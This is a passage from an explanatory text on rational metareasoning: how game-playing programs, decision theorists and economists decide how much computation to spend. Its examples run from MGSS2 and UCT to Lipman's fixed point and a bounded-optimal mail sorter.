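At depth six, MGSS2 examined about one position for every 61 examined by alpha-beta, and it won six games to two. Eight games are too few to show which program is stronger, because if the two were equally strong and there were no draws, MGSS2 would win at least six of eight about 14% of the time. But the difference in the number of positions examined is far too large to be due to chance.

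Examining fewer positions may not save time, because MGSS2 does more work on each one to estimate what examining it would be worth. Russell wrote that the exact expression for this was not easy to evaluate during play, and he used simplifications and precomputed tables instead. He doesn't report how long either program took, and MGSS2 would have saved no time if it spent 61 times as long on each position as the other program.

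Russell also adjusted the cost of time in these games, setting it for each depth so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as alpha-beta. We could describe MGSS2 as an agent that thinks until further thought isn't worth the time, but its code compares a statistical estimate with this tuned constant, which may have little to do with what a second is worth in a real game.

### When an ideal program would stop

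Hay and colleagues set out the problem that MGSS* solves only approximately. They treat it as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence, in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new state with a known probability. In their metalevel version, a state is the list of results the program has obtained so far. Its actions are the available computations and stopping. Each computation has a reward of −c, where c is its cost, and stopping has a reward equal to the expected utility of the best option given the results. The value of a policy is therefore

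V = E[max μᵢ − cN]

where μᵢ is the expected utility of option i when the program stops, and N is the number of computations it has performed.

This gives a limit on how much an optimal program computes on average. The results can't be worth more than perfect information, meaning knowledge of exactly what every option is worth. And the program must do at least as well as it would by stopping immediately. So

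E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

In the example with options A and B, perfect information (if that means knowing B's true success rate) would raise the expected value from 1/2 to 5/8. If each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, an optimal program therefore performs at most 12.5 simulations on average. Hay and colleagues also prove a limit on any single run, which comes to 22 simulations with the same subtraction. Each new result shifts the estimate less than the one before, so simulating eventually stops being worthwhile whatever the results are.

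There is not always such a limit, although it seems irrational to put more computation into a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues show this with an example in which the program believes that B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability, and A is still worth 1/2. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. If each simulation subtracts 0.008 from the payoff, the optimal policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two, however many simulations that takes.

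Suppose the program has done ten simulations, five of which succeeded. Its beliefs are the same as at the start, when simulating was worthwhile, so simulating is still worthwhile. The 0.08 it has already spent is gone whether it continues or not. Each pair of simulations produces one success and one failure with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but each of the two orders has probability 2/9). About 1.7% of runs therefore reach ten simulations with equal numbers of successes and failures. Those runs go on to at least twelve simulations and spend at least 0.096, although perfect information was worth only about 0.083 at the start.

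The program eventually stops with probability one, but no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough. Longer runs quickly become less likely, and the average here is only 3.6 simulations. Stopping the program as soon as it had used 0.083 would make it slightly worse on average. That may still be sensible if there is a deadline, which this version of the model leaves out.

Hay and colleagues also propose a "blinkered" policy as a compromise between the myopic policy and the optimal one. It considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. In the earlier example, it would find the plan that is worth 1/60. In a test with 25 options of unknown success rates, it did significantly better than every other policy they tried. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty for each simulation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single result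 could change its choice.

### Simulated moves are not slot machines

MGSS* needs an evaluation function, and nobody had a good one for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how this led researchers to Monte Carlo tree search, which can estimate a move's value by playing out many games from it and averaging the results. In its original form, the later moves of each game are largely random. The program builds a tree of the positions it has visited and uses earlier results to decide where to begin the next simulation.

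The best-known rule for this decision, UCT, comes from the theory of bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many plays. A common solution, UCB1, always plays the machine with the highest value of

x + √(2 ln N / n)

where x is the machine's average payout so far, n is the number of times the gambler has played it, and N is the total number of plays. The second term favours machines with few plays. UCT applies a rule of this kind at every position on the way down the tree.

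Hay and colleagues argue that UCT applies bandit methods to something that isn't a bandit problem. A gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, whereas a program that simulates a bad move loses only computing time, usually no more than a good move would take. Suppose two moves win 60% and 40% of their simulations. After 10,000 simulations, UCB1 will have given the weaker move only about 310 of them. This makes sense for a gambler, who collects the higher payout from the other 9,690 plays, but the program collects nothing from simulated wins and only needs to know which move is better. If it simulated each move 5,000 times, it would estimate the difference between them almost three times as precisely.

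Bandit methods also lack a rule for stopping, because the gambler in the bandit problem never leaves the machines to make a real choice. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) deals with this by fixing the number of simulations in advance and judging the program only by its final recommendation.

A less obvious difference from bandit problems is that a computation's value depends on the other options. In a standard bandit problem with independent machines and discounted future payouts, the gambler can score each machine from its own record alone and play the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that this method can fail for computations. In their example, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances. A third option has a known value. If that value is 0, finding out the first option's worth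 gains 0.25 on average, while finding out the second's gains nothing, because the program would take the second anyway. If the known value is 1, examining the second option gains 0.375 on average, and examining the first still gains 0.25. Changing the third option's known value therefore changes which of the other two the program should examine first.

Tuisov describes UCT as the result of several approximations to the value of computation. The program first ignores later computations. Then it considers only how a simulation affects the choice at each position along the path, not the choice of the actual move. Finally, it replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each continuation's value. The resulting rule takes little computation to apply, but it ignores how much the moves differ and the chance that a change deep in the tree will reach the top.

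Hay and colleagues tested an alternative in Go on a small, nine-by-nine board. They modified Pachi, a strong Go program, so that it used an estimated value of computation to choose among the actual moves and UCT everywhere below. They had no better rule for the lower positions, where the aim is to estimate a position's value and not to choose a move. They also had no probabilities to start from, so they used an upper limit on the value. In its simplest form, the limit for one more simulation of a move that isn't currently the best is

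2(1 − x_best)/n × exp(−1.37 × (x_best − x)² × n)

where x_best is the best move's average result, x is this move's average, and n is how often the program has simulated it. If the best move wins 60% of its simulations and another wins 50%, the limit for the second is about 1.7 in a million after 500 simulations of it and 0.35 in a million after 600. The program stops when every move's limit falls below a threshold, and saves its unused simulations for later turns.

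With a threshold of one in a million and 10,000 simulations per turn, the modified program won 64% of its games against the UCT version. Each setting had 1,000 games, so this is much stronger evidence than the eight games of Othello. The advantage was smaller with fewer simulations, because stopping early led to bad moves, and with more simulations, because the saved ones added little later in the game. Hay and colleagues chose the threshold by trying several in the same kind of match. They used Pachi's plain UCT engine rather than its most powerful one, because the extra features would have obscured the comparison.

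### What strong programs use

Strong chess programs seem to use simpler rules. Stockfish, a leading chess engine based on alpha-beta, calculates an ideal thinking time for each move and multiplies it by several factors, up to a maximum. This method was still in use in February 2025, when a development build corrected it (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250224-1815*, 2025). *Dev Builds » 20190114-0825* (VandeVondele, 2019) describes one such adjustment, which allowed the program to spend less time on a move that had remained the best through ten rounds of increasingly deep search. Such stability is a rough sign that more search won't change the choice, but the program doesn't estimate how much a change would gain.

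Leela Chess Zero, which uses Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network, has a rule closer to Russell and Wefald's. It plays the move with the most simulations and, according to Leela Chess Zero's *time management* (2018), stops simulating any move that can no longer catch the leader. If the leader has 700 simulations, the runner-up has 250 and only 100 remain, further search can't change the choice. According to a release note quoted in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480* (2018), the default was set so that the engine would sometimes stop even when further search could change the choice but was unlikely to.

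The time for each move comes from an even simpler calculation. Leela Chess Zero's *PR1195* proposes giving every move a search tree of the same size and using all the time by the end of the game. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, spends 5% of its remaining time on each move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Time manager Alphazero*. At that rate, a program uses about 40% of its time on the first ten moves, whether they are difficult or obvious.

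Speed is probably part of the explanation. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-type program that performs 100,000 simulations in under five seconds, or less than 50 microseconds each. Carefully estimating what a simulation is worth could easily take longer than running it. The hardware also works best when it evaluates many positions together, while a value-of-computation rule needs each result before it chooses the next computation. When Braun's program ran sixteen simulations at a time instead of one, a match took about 1.5 minutes instead of 18. Its measured strength fell by 45 Elo points, where a 100-point lead means scoring about 64%, but this loss was within the uncertainty of the match results. With only 100 simulations per move, the loss was about 235 points.

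Braun also tried three ways of giving some positions more search than others during training, when the program plays itself to produce examples for its neural network. The results therefore don't directly show what would work in a match. He first considered stopping a search when most simulations favoured one move. But in recorded searches, further search often helped most in positions where the simulations were moderately concentrated but more than one move was still a serious contender. The rule would have cut off search in those positions, so he dropped it without testing it in play.

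His second method used a neural network to predict how much search each position needed. It brought the program's move preferences closer to those of a much deeper search for about the same total computation, yet the trained program was roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. Braun suggests that a search can agree more closely with a deeper one without teaching the network anything new. The value of computation in a training search depends on what the next network learns from it as well as on the move it selects, and the method targeted only the move.

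The third method monitored each search as it ran and learned when to stop it. Its most aggressive setting skipped about 14% of the simulations, but training cycles became only about 3% faster, because most of the skipped simulations would have run while the program was busy with other work. Braun found no clear change in strength. He went back to giving every recorded move the same number of simulations, which rose from 300 to 800 during training.

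There is better evidence for detailed control when a program can run only a few computations. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve UCT's choice of simulations in the board game Hex. The learned rules beat UCT for smaller numbers of computations. During training, the program learns how to choose simulations, so it doesn't have to work out the value of each computation from scratch during play.

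## The regress of deciding how to decide

MGSS* chooses its computations with a formula, but Russell and Wefald had to choose the formula. If they chose it rationally, they presumably had a method for comparing formulas, and we can ask how they chose that method. Pressed far enough, this question becomes an argument that nobody ever chooses rationally:

1. A choice is rational only if the agent rationally chose the method that produced it.
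2. Choosing a method is also a choice.
3. So the agent must have rationally chosen the method for choosing the method, and the method for choosing that one, and so on without end.
4. No agent can make an endless series of choices before acting.
5. So no choice is rational.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. The driver at the fork seems rational in taking the left road, even if she has never asked herself why she compares expected utilities. But people disagree about which step of the argument is wrong, and even about what the problem is. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes a family of regress problems and cites the philosopher Holly Smith's 1991 essay *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?*

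The argument above conflates a regress of justification with a regress of running time. The regress of justification concerns what makes a method good to use if the agent hasn't used another good method to compare it with the alternatives. The regress of running time arises because each comparison takes time on the same brain or processor as the decision it is meant to improve. An agent can escape one regress without escaping the other. Someone who picks up an excellent habit by luck spends no time choosing it, but she can't say why she should trust it. A machine with unlimited speed could run any number of levels of comparison, but we could still ask what justifies the highest one.

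### When the levels add up

Suppose a decision takes one second, choosing how to make it takes a tenth of a second, choosing how to choose takes a hundredth, and so on. The extra time is

0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + … = 1/9

or about 11% of the original second, however many levels the agent adds. In general, if each level takes a fraction r of the time of the level below, the overhead is r/(1 − r). It is 100% when r is a half and 900% when r is 0.9. When r is 1, every level adds another full second, and the total has no limit.

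So step 4 of the argument isn't quite right, since an endless series of choices can fit into a finite time if they get quicker fast enough. This doesn't help much on a real computer. Pearson's processor carries out 300 billion instructions a second, which leaves three instructions for the eleventh level and less than one for the twelfth.

It is also unclear why higher-level problems should be quicker to solve. Thorstad thinks the effort of solving each higher problem rises rapidly, while the benefit soon shrinks. That seems right if the agent has to solve all of them afresh for each decision, but agents can often reuse a solution. A driver who spends an hour comparing navigation apps and then uses the chosen one for a thousand trips has added an average of 3.6 seconds to each trip.

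In one parable, a thinker that makes decisions slowly sets aside time to look for a faster method and finds one almost at once. Encouraged, it sets up a procedure for deciding when to look for better methods, then improves that procedure, then works on the procedure for improving procedures. Each addition speeds up the level below, but the thinker has not moved for a very long time, and a stupid but fast predator eats it.

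The first improvement may well have been worth making. If the search took an hour and the new method saves a minute per decision, the thinker would recover the hour after 60 decisions, but never got round to making them.

The agent also can't act quickly and justify each fast rule as it goes along. If applying a rule takes a millisecond and checking that it is the right rule takes a second, then every second of acting creates 1,000 seconds of checking. A theory of fast rules is therefore useful only if the agent can apply it as fast as the rules themselves, or has already applied it to a whole class of cases. If the agent relies on earlier checking, it still has to trust that the current case belongs to that class.

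### Stopping at a fixed level

The simplest answer is to stop somewhere. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster proposed that an agent should decide at some level to deliberate no further, and then satisfice. Thorstad replies that satisficing doesn't end the regress, because a satisficer needs an aspiration level, an order for examining the options, and a way of adjusting her aspirations, and people often deliberate about all of these. Acting without further thought also doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result.

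Both objections are fair, but they concern justification. A fixed stop does end the regress of running time, and every program discussed so far has one. MGSS* chooses which positions to examine but never checks whether its formula for valuing them is any good. A programmer can test whether two levels are better than one, or three better than two, by running the versions against each other. Braun did this with his board-game program and went back to a fixed number of simulations. Such tests justify the top level, though the program has no access to that justification, and the programmer also stops testing at some point.

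### Lipman's fixed point

Economists often explain imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure, given the time and effort that thinking takes. But if someone is too limited to find the best action, it seems odd to assume that she can find the best procedure. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, set out to show that the assumption is at least consistent.

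In his example, an agent can take either $100 or f(1) dollars, where f is a very complicated function. She can read the definition of f, but she doesn't know the value of f(1). A model in which she simply picks the larger sum leaves out her uncertainty and some of her options, such as trying to work out f(1) first. She may not know how long that would take or whether her calculator can do it, so she could also buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language. She may be unsure about these options too.

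Lipman describes this with two operations. U takes a set of options and gives everything the agent is uncertain about concerning them. D takes that uncertainty and gives the options she has for resolving it, along with the acts she started with. Applying U and then D to the original acts gives a larger set of options, and applying them again gives a larger one still. The regress ends if there is a set of options O for which

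O = D(U(O))

Such a set, called a fixed point, already contains every available way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about its members. The economist building the model goes through the sequence of larger and larger sets, but the agent doesn't have to.

Lipman needs few assumptions. Adding options to the model must not change how good the earlier ones look to the agent. There must also be a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of her uncertainty a single computation can draw on. Without this limit, there would be no fixed point. Ten possible states of the world have 2^10, or 1,024, subsets, and for each subset there could be a computation that reveals whether it contains the true state. There would always be more computations than states, even with infinitely many states, so the states could never represent everything she might be unsure about.

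The sequence generally doesn't stabilize, even once it has a level for every whole number. A plan might perform a computation from level 1, then one that first becomes available at level 2, then one from level 3, and so on. No level includes this plan, because it always needs computations from higher levels, but it becomes an option once all the levels are in place. The economist therefore has to add further levels, numbered with ordinals, which extend counting beyond all the whole numbers.

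Lipman proves that the sequence reaches a fixed point at a limit stage α exactly when, for every procedure d available there,

cf(α) > max(ξ, H_d)

Here ξ is the limit on what one computation can draw on, and H_d is the number of different histories of results that d could produce. The cofinality, cf(α), is the length of the shortest sequence of earlier stages whose limit is α. When cf(α) is large enough, no procedure can combine computations from enough earlier stages to lie beyond all of them. Lipman also shows that H_d is at most 1 + L + L² + …, where L is the number of possible outputs of a computation. Since there are stages with arbitrarily large cofinality, a fixed point must exist.

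For an ordinary computer with a deadline, the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are enough if its computations have finitely many possible outputs, its procedures have a limited number of steps, and ξ is finite. With yes-or-no outputs and at most eight steps, for instance, a procedure has no more than 511 possible histories.

The theorem shows that a fixed point exists but not how to construct it. Lipman also assumes, rather than proves, that the agent chooses whatever looks best to her in the final set, arguing that nothing else could explain her choice. Suppose she gives f(1) a 10% chance of being $200 and a 90% chance of being zero, and working it out would cost her $15. The expected value of computing is then 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 100 − 15 = $95, so she takes the $100. Her choice is optimal in Lipman's sense even if f(1) is actually $200.

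Lipman's principle that an agent chooses what looks best to her is hard to refute. Picking the best-looking option from a very long list takes computation too, and she might miss it. Lipman could reply that an option she has overlooked doesn't look best to her, but then the principle is nearly true by definition. His theorem does answer the charge that economists contradict themselves by combining limited rationality with optimal procedures. But it leaves open how an agent should form her first impressions, on which her choices depend entirely. Lipman calls this an important and difficult problem, and he points out that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

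Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser also studied infinite sequences of decision problems, in a 1988 paper that Lipman found only after finishing his own. He says their approach and conclusions are quite different from his. In later work, Mongin looked for convergence on an act, meaning a level above which the rational option always leads to the same act in the end. According to Thorstad, Mongin found in 2000 that a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation procedure returns the same act whatever the world is like. Someone who takes an umbrella every day regardless of the forecast has such a procedure, and she gains nothing by looking at the forecast.

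### Judging each level separately

Thorstad connects the regress with a second paradox, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality. A woman needs a hotel room for a conference. She decides to take the first one she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This is a sensible way to choose, but it leads her to pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. A rational method seems to have produced an irrational booking. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth.

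Thorstad would rather not say this, and he reviews two ways to avoid it. One, the way of weakening, lowers the standard so that an act is rational if it is good enough. Elster's answer to the regress relies on something similar. Thorstad objects with a case from the philosopher Michael Slote, who defends satisficing. A woman sells her house for a satisfactory price, though she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Unlike Simon's seller, who settled because he didn't know what later buyers would offer, she has no reason to turn down the extra money.

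The way of indirection makes an act rational whenever it results from rational deliberation. Thorstad counts Lipman's model as an example, since whatever the best option in the final set leads to would count as rational. He objects to this approach using a well-known puzzle, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They use a quick method that they could have overridden. Overriding every quick method would take far too much effort, so a good policy for when to override will sometimes allow a mistake. The belief that the ball costs 10 cents surely isn't rational, even if the policy that allowed it is. If rational policies made their results rational, that belief would be rational too.

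Thorstad's own answer, level separation, applies the same standard directly to each level. A booking is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way does, counting the effort it takes. The woman therefore deliberated rationally and booked irrationally, which is not a paradox because the two judgments are about different things. He adds that in most contexts we should pay at least as much attention to how people deliberate as to what they do.

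This amounts to rejecting step 1 of the regress argument. An act or a method can be rational even if nobody chose the method used to select it. Thorstad thinks we may face only the first few levels of the regress, because we can't respond to considerations at higher levels. Where a higher level does exist, the rational response may be to do nothing. His example is twelfth-order deliberation, which would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting.

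This seems the best answer to the regress of justification. It extends the distinction between a criterion and a procedure to every level, but it gives the agent little help with running time. Suppose the $100 room would be worth 20 units more to the woman than the one she booked, but she would lose 30 units by searching for it. Thorstad's view implies that she booked the wrong room, yet anything she could have done to find the right one would have left her worse off. So calling her choice irrational can't mean that she should have gone about it differently.

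Thorstad accepts verdicts of this kind even when they sound harsh. He describes a mother who is so occupied with work, food and bills that she borrows too much, and her family loses its home. He says that she allocated her attention rationally but that her family can still blame her for the loan. It seems more natural to call the loan a mistake that nobody was to blame for.

### How hard it is to allocate thinking time

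Russell and Subramanian remarked that working out the ideal amount of thought is often harder than solving the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, used standard classes of difficulty to give precise results about how hard it can be. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield quick methods for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

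In Conitzer and Sandholm's first example, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. A program can improve the default routes in any city, and the company knows exactly how much it would save for each hour of computing. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With one more hour, it should instead spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time in this way is NP-complete, even though nothing about it is uncertain.

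Their second example is a robot that can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1. Gold is worth 5 and has a 1/8 chance of being at site A, silver is worth 3 and has a 1/2 chance of being at site B, and copper is worth 2 and has a 1/2 chance of being at site C. An unsuccessful dig is worth nothing. Testing for silver takes three units of time, and testing for either of the others takes two. The tests for silver and copper are always right, while the test for gold is right 14 times in 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because finding copper could no longer change its choice. If it doesn't, it should test for copper. This plan raises its expected utility from 1.5 to about 2.28. Just deciding which option to test first is NP-hard, even if each option has at most one test with two possible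 results.

A third robot comes to a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. Any mistake destroys the robot, so it has to be certain before it does anything but walk away. It can check whether it is indoors, drop something and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for one check, it should find out whether it is indoors, the only check that could identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something, even though that can't identify the gap by itself. Starting this way has an expected utility of 5/12, compared with 1/3 for starting with either of the other checks. A myopic policy would choose its first check as if there were no second, so it would start by finding out whether it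 is indoors.

Choosing the checks is NP-hard even if the type of gap determines the answer to each check. If the answers are partly random, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this their most significant result.

These results concern the worst cases as problems grow. They imply that no program can quickly find the best allocation in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They don't imply that the cases an agent meets are hard. There are only 21 ways to divide five whole hours among three cities, and a person could check them all. With 100 cities there are about 92 million, but a program needn't list them. It can take the cities one at a time and record the best saving for each number of hours used so far, which requires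 about 2,100 additions. This is fast because the number of hours is small. Conitzer and Sandholm's proof for this problem doesn't rule out such methods.

The allocation also becomes easy if every extra hour spent on a city saves less than the one before, because the company can give each hour to the city where it saves the most. Conitzer and Sandholm warn that real programs often don't follow this pattern. Some save nothing during a setup phase, and others stop improving until they switch to a new kind of search.

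The results also don't rule out finding an allocation nearly as good as the best one. Conitzer and Sandholm say they aren't arguing against metareasoning. They suggest looking for approximate methods that are always fast and exact methods that are usually fast. They also suggest developing programs to control the metareasoning, which would add another level to the regress.

### Dividing the time and working ahead

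The computer scientists Eric Horvitz and John Breese addressed the regress of running time in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, which they wrote in 1990 and put online in 2021. An agent that spends time on metareasoning has less left for carrying out a solution, so they ask how it should divide its time between the two. One way to keep the regress from starting again is to treat the time this analysis takes as a constant.

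Suppose that an agent's utility after working on a problem for t seconds is given by

utility = 1 − e^(−0.1t) − ct

where c is the cost of each second of delay. The part before the cost rises quickly at the start and then levels off below 1. If c is 0.04, the ideal time is 9.16 seconds, and the agent ends up with a utility of 0.23. If c is 0.08, the ideal time falls to 2.23 seconds and the utility to 0.02.

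The constant matters more than it might seem. Suppose working out the ideal time takes one second, and compare doing so with always spending five seconds or always acting at once.

| Cost of delay per second | Ideal time, if finding it is free | Ideal time, if finding it takes a second | Always five seconds | Acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0 |

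The crude five-second rule does as well as the calculation when delay does little harm, and the calculation is the worst choice when delay does a lot. An agent that knew which situation it was in could do well without calculating, but it would have to find that out with little time and computation.

An agent can also do some of its thinking before a problem arrives. Horvitz (1989), in *Rational Metareasoning and Compilation for Optimizing Decisions under Bounded Resources*, recommended combining deliberation with actions computed in advance. He later studied how a machine can best use time when it would otherwise be idle, which he called continual computation. One paper in *Bounded optimality*, an annotated list of his papers, applies this idea to fetching and storing content over limited-capacity connections before anyone asks for it.

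Suppose each second of computation lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 if done in idle time, and by 0.04 once the problem has arrived. If the problem is certain to come up, the agent should work on it for 23 seconds beforehand, which raises its utility from 0.23 to 0.67. If the problem may never come up, each second of working ahead loses 0.01 for certain and saves 0.04 only if the problem arrives, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is better than one in four. Storing the answers also takes memory, and the agent has to find the right one when it needs it. A designer can also do the work before the machine runs, by comparing whole programs and installing the one that should do best.

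## Designing a mail sorter for unpredictable deadlines

A mail-sorting machine reads the address on a letter and sends the letter to a bin. It must finish before the next letter arrives, and that time can't be predicted exactly. Russell and Subramanian use this machine to show how a designer can decide, before any mail arrives, how much the machine should compute. The designer compares whole programs, installs the one with the highest expected utility, and leaves it running, whereas MGSS* chose individual computations during a game.

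### What a machine can do in time

To compare programs, the designer needs to know what each one does on a given machine, and when. The agent function f gives both:

action at t = f(everything perceived up to t)

The machine M runs the agent program l one time step at a time. In each step, M takes in a new percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, updates its memory and produces an action. Running l on M therefore produces one particular agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(l, M). The functions that M can produce with some program make up its feasible set:

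Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run}

The ideal function for the sorter gives the correct bin the moment a letter arrives. This function is easy to define, but no program produces it, because reading an address takes time. A chess program that searches every line to the end doesn't produce the ideal function for chess either, because it doesn't account for the time limit.

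Better programming can't always close this gap. *Looped Actor* (2026) proves this with a task designed to defeat fast programs. Some inputs describe a program. The reward rule runs that program on the same input for a limited number of steps and, if it answers in time, rewards the opposite answer. Any program short enough to fit in the input that always finishes within the limit will therefore be wrong about the input that describes it. The right answers are computable, since the reward rule computes them, but a program that always gives them must sometimes run past the limit.

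Since the ideal function is usually out of reach, Russell and Subramanian ask for the best feasible one. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility of running program l on machine M, averaged over a set of environments **E** according to how probable each one is. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**)

where argmax picks out the program with the highest value among all those M can run. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain it. A sorter can be bounded optimal without representing the value of a correctly delivered letter anywhere in its code.

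Unlike Good's Type II rationality, bounded optimality counts the time spent choosing how to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian read Good as seeking the best deliberation for each decision, without counting the work of choosing it. In their own definition, any metareasoning is part of the program, so the machine has to run it and the delay lowers V. A program that reasons about its own reasoning is bounded optimal only if this improves its actions enough to make up for the delay. This deals with the regress of running time inside the machine, because the time spent at every level the designer installs counts toward the same total.

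### Recognisers and deadlines

The sorter's program is a fixed list of recognisers, each of which reads the address from scratch. Each recogniser has a running time and a quality, which here is the probability that it picks the right bin. The machine runs them in order and keeps the answer from the best one that has finished. When a signal announces the next letter, the machine immediately sends the current letter to the bin chosen by that recogniser. If no recogniser has finished, it sends the current letter to a reject bin, so it never jams.

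Suppose there are three recognisers: a quick one with quality 0.2 that takes 2 seconds, a middle one with quality 0.5 that takes 5 seconds, and a slow one with quality 0.7 that takes 7 seconds. If the next letter always arrives exactly 6 seconds later, the designer should install only the middle recogniser. For any fixed deadline, the best program is the single most accurate recogniser that can finish in time. Running a quicker one first wastes time, because the machine would never act on its answer.

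A single recogniser is also best if there is no deadline but each second has a fixed cost c, as when a taxi is waiting. The designer should then choose the recogniser whose quality minus c times its running time is highest. If c is 0.05, the three recognisers are worth 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the slow one is best.

A list can become useful when the deadline is random. Let P(t) be the probability that the next letter has arrived by time t, and let Tᵢ be the time at which the i-th recogniser on the list finishes. If the list runs from worst to best, its value is

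V = Σ qᵢ × [P(Tᵢ₊₁) − P(Tᵢ)]

where qᵢ is the quality of the i-th recogniser. The bracket is the probability that the letter arrives after that recogniser has finished but before the next one has. For the last recogniser on the list, P(Tᵢ₊₁) is 1.

In Russell and Subramanian's example, the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. If the machine runs all three recognisers, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, and the value is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) + 0.7 × 0 = 0.25. The slow recogniser contributes nothing because the next letter always arrives before it finishes.

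| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, middle | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| Quick, slow | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| Middle, slow | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| Quick, middle, slow | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Russell and Subramanian's example of a bounded-optimal program runs the quick recogniser and then the middle one. The table shows that the middle recogniser alone does just as well, so the example doesn't yet show that a list is better than a single recogniser.

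### Performance profiles and anytime algorithms

A performance profile makes the reason for the tie easier to see. It gives the quality of the answer the machine would use if the deadline came at time t. Running the quick recogniser and then the middle one gives a profile of 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 from then until 7 seconds, and 0.5 afterwards. Running the middle recogniser alone gives 0 until 5 seconds and 0.5 afterwards. When the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment, a program's value is the average height of its profile.

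Running the quick recogniser first gives the machine an answer of quality 0.2 during the 5 seconds that the middle one takes, but delays the better answer by 2 seconds. The gain is 5 × 0.2 = 1 and the loss is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so they cancel. With this kind of deadline, running one recogniser before another helps only if the first has more quality per second of running time than the second, and all three recognisers in the example have 0.1. If the quick one had a quality of 0.3, the two-step program would be worth 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the middle recogniser alone.

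A program whose profile is never lower than another's is at least as good for every pattern of deadlines. The two profiles here cross, so the designer has to know something about the deadlines to choose between them. The two-step program is better if a letter arrives after 4 seconds, and the middle recogniser alone is better if it arrives after 6 seconds.

An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far, and its answers improve as time passes. For example, a chess program can search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move from the deepest search it has completed. The sorter's lists work the same way. A single slow recogniser is closer to a contract algorithm, which must be given its time limit in advance and may have no answer if the deadline comes early.

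Profiles also help the designer search for the best list. Some best list always runs its recognisers in order of increasing quality, because a worse recogniser that comes after a better one only causes delay. With 40 recognisers, this still leaves about a trillion lists. Russell and Subramanian avoid examining them one by one by building up a table of the best value of any list that ends with recogniser i at time t. Adding recogniser i after recogniser k increases the value by

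(qᵢ − qₖ) × [1 − P(t)]

which is the improvement in quality multiplied by the probability that the letter hasn't yet arrived. If the recognisers take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, filling in the table requires at most about 1.3 million comparisons. An ordinary computer can do this almost instantly.

### What the simulation found

Russell and Subramanian tested this method on a simulated sorter with 40 recognisers of that kind. They assumed that a recogniser running for t seconds picks the right bin with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second, 93% after three and 99.5% after six. The gaps between letters followed a Poisson distribution, and a program's score combined its accuracy, its rejection rate and its sorting speed.

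They compared the best list with three programs that each used only one recogniser and otherwise rejected the letter. The first used the best single recogniser. The second used the recogniser whose running time equalled the average gap, so it finished for about half the letters. The third used one that finished for 90% of them.

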